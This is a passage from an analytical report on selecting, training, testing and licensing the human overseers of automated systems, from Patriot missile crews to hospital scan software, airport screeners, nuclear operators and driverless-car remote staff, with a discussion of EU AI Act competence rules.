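The comparison covers only two of the four cells in the person-system model, because neither service operated the other's system. Experience, instructions, displays, missions and command climate all differed. The incidents were 15 years apart, and we can't tell from these accounts how many aircraft each system handled safely. The comparison therefore can't show whether Navy crews would have done better with Patriot, let alone whether better selection would have been the reason.

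Israel's Patriot crews would be a better test of how much the crew matters, because they were different people using much the same system. A useful comparison would require data on their errors in similar airspace, but Hawley and colleagues describe only their training.

Comparing Patriot's record in 1991 and 2003 also can't isolate the effect of crew experience. Crews were more experienced in 1991, and there were reports of close calls but no friendly aircraft shot down. However, those reports are anecdotal, and the Army had upgraded Patriot and made automatic mode the norm before 2003. Any of these changes, including having fewer experienced operators, may have made the difference.

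The evidence better supports a combination of causes than a ranking of them. The F/A-18 was lost because of a false track, a unit in automatic mode, an order with an unintended effect and an aircraft in the missile's path. If any one of these had been absent, the aircraft would probably have survived, so dividing the loss into percentages for people and design would be meaningless. In his causal model, Hawley traces both incidents to poorly planned automation, known faults that nobody fixed, excessive trust, drill-based training and inexperienced staff. Only the last is mainly about who got the job. A Defense Science Board review for the Pentagon likewise found a series of human and machine failures.

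Hawley warned about these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. That makes his explanation more credible than one invented after the event. But correctly predicting that crews would trust the computer too much doesn't show how much it would have helped to have more experienced crews.

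### What the Army changed

After 2003 the Army added more oversight to engagement decisions and put incidents like the two shootdowns into training. Instructors taught operators to question the computer's identification of a track. A feature called Weapon Safe replaced the practice of leaving launchers on standby, and it requires an operator to approve each engagement explicitly. Bringing a launcher to ready fired a missile in the F/A-18 incident, but it no longer does so by itself. This protection works whoever is on duty, but it can't stop a crew from approving an engagement against a false track.

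The Army also tried moving firing decisions from a small crew in a van to a larger coordination centre, similar to the one on Aegis ships. When it tested this centre with new Patriot software, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. The crews hadn't reached the required standard before the test, and organisers rewrote some events to work around the crews' weaknesses, so, as Hawley points out, nobody could tell whether the results reflected the system, the crews or both.

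Training changed less than equipment did. Hawley's team demonstrated a programme of supervised practice with expert instructors and reported positive results. The Army let units buy the training equipment but did little else to adopt the method. The Pentagon's director of operational testing later concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

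Graves and colleagues developed a computer-based course in decision-making for Patriot crews. Soldiers rated their own skills before and after it, and the ratings rose significantly in 6 of 11 areas. People often feel that a course has helped them, so the higher ratings don't show that the soldiers would identify aircraft more accurately.

None of these accounts measures how much the changes reduced wrong engagements, and combat records would be a poor way to find out. If the true rate of wrong engagements had stayed at 18%, a campaign with another 11 engagements would still have an 11% chance of hitting no friendly aircraft.

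Simulation could provide many more cases. Before overseas missions, a team from outside the unit already tests Patriot crews in three or four simulated air battles a day. If the team gave the same battles to crews led by lieutenants and crews led by warrant officers, it could at least measure how much the two groups differ. Its operators currently adapt the battles to each unit's mission and change them as the crew responds. This is good for training, but one crew's errors can't be compared directly with another's.

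## Recruitment, training and legal requirements for high-stakes deployments

Like the Army with its Patriot crews, a hospital that buys software to look for bleeding in head scans has to staff the system before it knows how well its overseers will catch failures. But it can plan hiring, training and testing so that each step shows whether the earlier ones worked.

### Defining the failures to catch

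The hospital should first list the failures it expects an overseer to catch. It can collect them from the supplier's tests, other hospitals' incident reports and a trial run on old scans with known diagnoses. For each failure, it needs to know what evidence appears on the overseer's screen, how much time they have, and what they can do about it.

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for human oversight, with fields for the system's known failure modes, the overseers' skills and authority, and the rules for stepping in. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, applying it revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They don't report whether organisations that use the template catch more failures.

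The list also affects whom to hire. Someone who takes over when the system stops needs to be able to do the job unaided at short notice, while someone who looks for errors as it runs needs to know what a correct output looks like.

Making the list takes a few days of specialists' time, much less than the later steps. It will be incomplete, because some failures won't have occurred to anyone. It may also show that some errors don't appear on the overseer's screen. If 25 errors in 100 don't appear, hiring better overseers can't raise the share caught above 75%.

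### Recruiting and testing applicants

The experiments in Zambia and Uganda showed that a job advertisement influences who applies, so the hospital should describe the work accurately, including the long quiet shifts. It then has to find out which applicants can do the work.

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding process for selecting and training annotators. The researchers needed people to correct an AI system's descriptions of short videos, including details such as whether a camera moved forward or only zoomed in. They recruited mainly people with experience in film, motion design or games, and more than 600 applied. Applicants studied the project's definitions and then took several rounds of multiple-choice exams covering over 150 videos. Anyone who couldn't reach 90% in a section after three attempts had to leave.

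It is unclear how many people passed the screening. One passage gives a figure of roughly 100, while another says that roughly 50 passed all the exams and about 30 of them scored above 90%. About 20 people went on to write corrections, and about eight of those became reviewers.

Allowing three attempts makes a test much easier to pass. A candidate with a 30% chance of passing each time has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three tries. Allowing retakes is reasonable if candidates learn between attempts and each attempt uses new items.

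Work samples like these predict later performance moderately well on average. The hospital should include the software's real mistakes in the sample and score misses and false alarms separately. Preparing the answer key takes the most work. If two senior radiologists each spend five minutes per scan on 200 scans, the key takes about 33 hours in total. The test loses its value once applicants pass the answers on, so the hospital has to keep replacing scans.

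### What training adds

Even an experienced radiologist has to learn how a particular AI system fails. The EDPS recommends that training cover how the system works, examples of its failures, the tools for regaining control, and whether misses or false alarms matter more in the job. When there is no clear right answer, as in judging whether a comment is toxic, operators also need criteria for a good decision.

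People also learn by doing the work, though perhaps less than they think. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 annotators who looked for 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery, in AI-written conversations. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each annotator labelled 30 conversations, about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again.

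The annotators' average time per conversation fell from 6.6 minutes to 5.9, and they felt more competent. It is harder to tell whether they became more accurate, because there was no answer key. Agreement among the experts rose from 0.383 to 0.405 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while among the others it hardly changed (0.290 and 0.286). Only the experts listed more intentions and consequences the second time. This suggests that practice helps most when people already know the field, but there were only ten experts.

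Markiewicz and colleagues also gave a language model 30 labelled conversations as examples and compared its labels with those from the main batch. They measured overlap as the number of techniques in both sets of labels divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.521 when the examples used the annotators' early labels and 0.536 when they used the later ones. The gain is small, and the same annotators had labelled the main batch, so the later labels may have led to a closer match simply because the annotators had settled into habits, good or bad. An employer who wants practice to correct mistakes therefore has to provide feedback based on trusted answers.

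In the video project, new annotators typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training with such feedback to reach 90% accuracy on exam questions they hadn't seen. Cen and colleagues say this training was their largest cost and the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 videos. A few highly motivated people from outside the industry reached a professional standard after more than three months, so training can replace experience for some. But weak candidates had to leave during training, so the accuracy of those who remained reflects selection as well as training.

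Training can also expose operators to the automation's failures. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting the software's advice. The exposure reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it, and the experiment was too small to show how many wrong decisions such training prevents.

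Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss a problem when the system gave no alert. This limit is serious for head scans, where the most dangerous failure is a bleed that the software doesn't flag. The doctors in Pakistan still lost 14 points to faulty advice after a 20-hour course, which is another reason not to treat a completed course as proof of competence.

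The hospital should train overseers on both kinds of failure and hold back some of the software's errors for testing. It should also watch for overcorrection, because people who have just seen dozens of errors may start rejecting correct results. This would look like an improvement on a test that counts only caught errors.

### Trial period and assignment

New overseers can start by making practice decisions that aren't used. In the video project, people promoted to correcting captions first worked through 100 examples and compared their corrections with experts' versions. In the hospital, a new overseer could judge the software's results while a senior radiologist makes the real decision, though the hospital would be paying two people for one job during the trial.

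A trial should last until the overseer has faced enough software errors, not for a fixed number of months. Suppose the software is wrong once in 200 scans and the overseer sees 60 scans a day. In 60 working days, the overseer will see only about 18 errors. Someone who catches 80% of errors has a 2% chance of catching all 18, so the trial will expose most weak overseers. But someone who catches 95% has a 40% chance, and someone who catches 99% has an 83% chance, so the trial can't reliably separate good overseers from excellent ones. New staff may also be unusually careful while a senior colleague is watching.

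The hospital then has to decide who works on what, and with whom. The EDPS recommends the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks important decisions. The second person can review the first one's decision or judge the case without seeing it. Judging separately lets both people work at the same time, which suits fast-paced work, and keeps either from being swayed by the other's decision. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews missed failures and followed wrong advice as often as people working alone.

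If two overseers each catch 80% of errors independently, together they catch 96%. If the second catches only a quarter of what the first misses, because the software directs both to the same places, they catch 85%. The salary bill doubles either way. If there is time, overseers can also record their own judgement before seeing the software's result.

### Threat image projection

Once overseers work alone, the hospital needs seeded failures to find out what they catch. Airports have used a version of this for decades. Threat image projection, or TIP, inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, a message reveals that the threat was artificial, and if the screener lets the bag through, a message reports the miss. The screener then has to look at the bag again without the false item, because it might contain a real one.

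The EDPS presents TIP as a way to keep people attentive as well as to measure their performance. The laboratory research on rare targets partly supports this. In those experiments, bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also raised false alarms, so an airport that uses TIP should track how often screeners stop harmless bags.

Threat image projection (TIP) measures individual screeners less precisely than it appears to. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger concluded in 2005 that airports should pool each screener's results to get enough data and use a large library of representative threats. They also recommended allowing for the difficulty of each image, because a gun lying flat in a half-empty bag is much easier to find than one on its edge among cables.

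Screeners can also learn to recognise the false threats used to test them. A screener who sees ten false threats per shift and works 200 shifts a year will see each image in a library of 2,000 about once a year, but each image in a library of 200 about ten times. An odd edge or a position where no real object could lie may also give a false threat away. Suppose a screener recognises 20% of the false threats in these ways and finds 60% of the rest by searching properly. The recorded detection rate is then 68% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60), although the screener would find only 60% of real threats.

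Airports can check for this by comparing detection of new and old images, or by sending inspectors through with dummy weapons. In 2015 ABC News reported that US undercover teams got mock weapons or explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. This shows that an airport can't judge a checkpoint by TIP results alone, though the failure rate doesn't measure how well screeners read X-rays, because the tests covered body searches as well as bags.

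To seed its own failures, the hospital could add archived scans with known bleeds to the worklist and remove the software's flags. This is safer than falsifying a current patient's result, but the hospital must still keep the seeded cases from reaching a treating doctor. If the supplier trains the software on overseers' corrections, the supplier must exclude the seeded cases from the training data.

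If every alarm turns out to be a test, overseers may come to expect a message of congratulation and react slowly to a real failure. Occasional drills that require them to telephone the ward and stop the software would test how they respond to a failure as well as whether they detect it.

### Retesting, retraining and removal

An overseer's performance can change after hiring. Overseers may lose skill by relying on AI, and a software update can replace familiar errors with new ones. The hospital should retest all overseers at fixed intervals and after each major update.

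Removing people after one failed test would lose many good overseers. With 124 seeded failures and two misses allowed, an overseer who catches 99% has a 13% chance of failing a given test and, with four tests a year, a 42% chance of failing at least one. If the hospital instead retrains people after one failure and removes them only after two in a row, this overseer's chance of being removed falls to about 5% a year, even if the retraining achieves nothing. An overseer who catches only 95% has a 90% chance of failing the first two tests, so the more lenient rule still removes most weak overseers within six months.

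The video project tied pay and promotion to continuous checks. Annotators earned $30 for a set of ten videos, or about $12 an hour at the reported average of 15 minutes per video. They received another $5 if every task was at least 90% accurate, and lost $5, $10 or $15 if accuracy on any task fell to 70%, 50% or 30%. Annotators who scored 80% to 90% on three sets in a row and finished at least one set a day could become reviewers.

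Reviewers earned $15 for checking a very accurate set and up to $35 for one full of errors. This paid them for the extra work of correcting, but it also gave them a reason to report errors that weren't there. Annotators could therefore appeal, and managers checked reviewers' work at random. Reviewers whose work had major problems had to redo the batch, and they were suspended after three such incidents.

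Cen and colleagues didn't compare these pay rules with others, so the rules' effect is unknown. They did compare training data from before and after the reviewers' check. A model trained on the unchecked data chose the better of two captions 73.1% of the time, while one trained on the checked data did so 89.8% of the time. The annotators were the same, so the difference is due to the check. The true effect may be smaller, because the test captions came from the same review process.

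### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, weakened one duty concerning staff and postponed others.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*, companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. Under the new text, they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the burden on smaller firms as one reason for the change. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, describes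 the new duty as closer to an obligation of means, which requires companies to make an effort, than an obligation of result, which would require their staff to reach a standard.

Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *AI literacy* that companies do not need a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. It still advises them to keep training records, because a lack of AI literacy that leads to harm could count as a breach of their duty of care.

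The Act sets stricter duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override outputs, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent and trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, as Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations* also notes. The Act allows exceptions to this rule for some police and border uses.

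Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the Omnibus left this wording unchanged.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. According to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in areas such as employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU sector laws. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. AI interviewers that screen job applicants belong to the employment category, so a company that uses one to hire overseers will also need competent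 overseers for the interviewer.

The Act requires overseers to have "necessary competence" but sets no exam, minimum catch rate or retesting interval. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisation chart as if it proved they had suitable overseers. Article 10 is vaguer still about annotators, listing labelling among the data practices that providers of high-risk systems must manage without specifying who may do it. The Act doesn't cover military systems such as Patriot.

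The EDPS adds some detail, though it stresses that its guidance isn't a legal interpretation. Its operator profile calls for suitable intentions and expertise in the relevant field, such as radiology for software that reads medical scans. A hospital can test expertise directly, but intentions are much harder to test, and the EDPS says deadlines, cost limits and profit targets shape them after hiring.

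### Licensing nuclear reactor operators

US nuclear power is an example of a full competence regime. Only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and supervised trainees may operate a commercial reactor's controls. Candidates for a licence usually train for well over a year, then take a written examination with a pass mark of 80% and an operating test that includes emergencies on a control room simulator.

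The licence applies to a particular plant and expires after six years. Operators need a medical examination every two years. They must also complete a continuous requalification programme, with an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before working independently again. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, so these details may change.

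Passing the licensing examination doesn't guarantee good performance in an accident, even though the regime covers nearly every step of staffing and an independent regulator enforces it. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. They then cut back the emergency cooling water. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that candidates from the plant had scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing tests.

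The commission blamed inadequate training as well as the confusing control room. The industry and the NRC then improved simulators, training, procedures and displays together, so the industry's later safety record can't show how much licensing individual operators contributed. There is also no group of unlicensed operators for comparison.

The regime would also be hard to transfer to AI systems. A reactor changes slowly, so a two-year cycle makes sense. If a supplier updates its software every two months, overseers will work with 12 versions in that time. A useful licence for overseeing AI would require a new test after any update that changes how the system fails, and the test would have to include failures the operator hasn't rehearsed.

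### Remote staff of driverless cars

Self-driving companies described much lighter requirements in their 2026 letters to Senator Markey. The companies write and grade their own tests, and outsiders can't see the results.

Most of Waymo's entry requirements concern driving, although its remote workers mainly look at camera images and answer questions. The worker who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin presumably met all of these requirements. A better test would give applicants past requests with known answers, including many in which the car's own interpretation was wrong.

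Governments differ on whom they regulate in driverless vehicle services. In the US, federal safety standards apply to vehicles and states license drivers, so a worker who gives a car guidance without steering it can be covered by neither. California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required companies to certify that each remote operator had suitable training and the right class of licence. Germany's 2022 ordinance went further by requiring the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle to have a degree in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering, or a state technician's qualification. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead provides for licensing the company that runs the service.

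An engineering degree may help someone diagnose a stranded vehicle, but it is unlikely to help them recognise a school bus's lights. Licensing the company seems more promising, because the company controls the questions, displays and workload as well as the hiring. Licensing works only if the regulator also checks how often the company's remote staff give wrong answers.

### Whether competence rules shift the blame

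In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and concludes that people can't reliably perform the oversight the policies depend on. He argues that the policies can do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and by letting suppliers and agencies escape responsibility because a person was supposed to catch the errors. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

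Competence requirements could make overseers even easier to blame for accidents, especially if their certificates are impressive. A hospital could produce the overseer's certificate and say that a qualified person had failed.

The main reply is that organisations should have to prove that their human oversight works before relying on it. Green proposes that agencies justify any human oversight with empirical evidence and submit that justification to public review before they adopt an algorithm. The EDPS discusses a related proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations publish the results when they test their human oversight. These requirements would shift the burden from overseers, who usually can't change the system, to the organisation that can.

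Suitable evidence would show how often ordinary staff on ordinary shifts catch realistic seeded failures, and how often they raise false alarms. Agreement with the system isn't enough. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time, but that figure means little without the system's error rate.

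A small clinic with five overseers may never collect enough test results to show that they catch failures, though several clinics with the same software could pool theirs. Organisations may also plant easy failures in the tests to improve their scores, so an outside body should choose the failures. Tests can't cover failures that nobody has imagined, so organisations shouldn't count the overseer as a safeguard against these and should limit the harm in some other way.

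### Choosing between staff, training and redesign

Suppose a hospital group's software makes 1,000 serious errors a year in 100,000 scans (all figures here are invented). For 250 of these errors, the overseer's screen shows no sign of a problem, because it displays only the images the software selected. Overseers catch 600 (80%) of the other 750. So 400 errors get through, 250 hidden and 150 visible.

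The group can spend $200,000 a year on one improvement. It could raise pay and hire the top 20% of applicants by a work-sample test with a validity of 0.33. If the overseers' catch rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the expected gain is 0.33 × 1.40 × 8, or 3.7 points. It could give all overseers regular training on the software's failures, which raised catch rates by 6 points in a pilot. Or it could change the display to show the whole scan, so that overseers would catch 60% of the errors that are now hidden.

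| Option | Errors prevented per year | Cost per error prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Better staff, once all have been replaced | 28 | $7,200 |
| More training | 45 | $4,400 |
| New display | 150 | $1,300 |

Hiring better staff also takes the longest to reduce errors. If a fifth of the overseers leave each year, the new hiring policy prevents only about six errors in its first year.

The ranking depends on the figures. The new display beats training only if more than about 90 of the 1,000 errors are hidden. Better hiring would eventually beat training if the overseers' catch rates had a standard deviation above 13 points, because the best applicants would then be much better than average.

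False alarms could also change the choice. If the fuller display leads overseers to overturn another 0.2% of the 99,000 correct results, it adds 198 false alarms. Combined with 150 fewer misses, this reduces total harm if a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, but increases it if the two are equally harmful.

The group can estimate most of these figures before it spends the money. Specialists can review 100 past errors as the overseers saw them and count how many left any visible sign. The group can also insert deliberate failures to measure how much overseers differ, and run a pilot that trains a randomly chosen half of them to measure the effect of training. If the new display proves to be the better option, the group should repeat the training pilot after installing it. With all 1,000 errors visible, the same 6-point gain would prevent 60 errors a year instead of 45.
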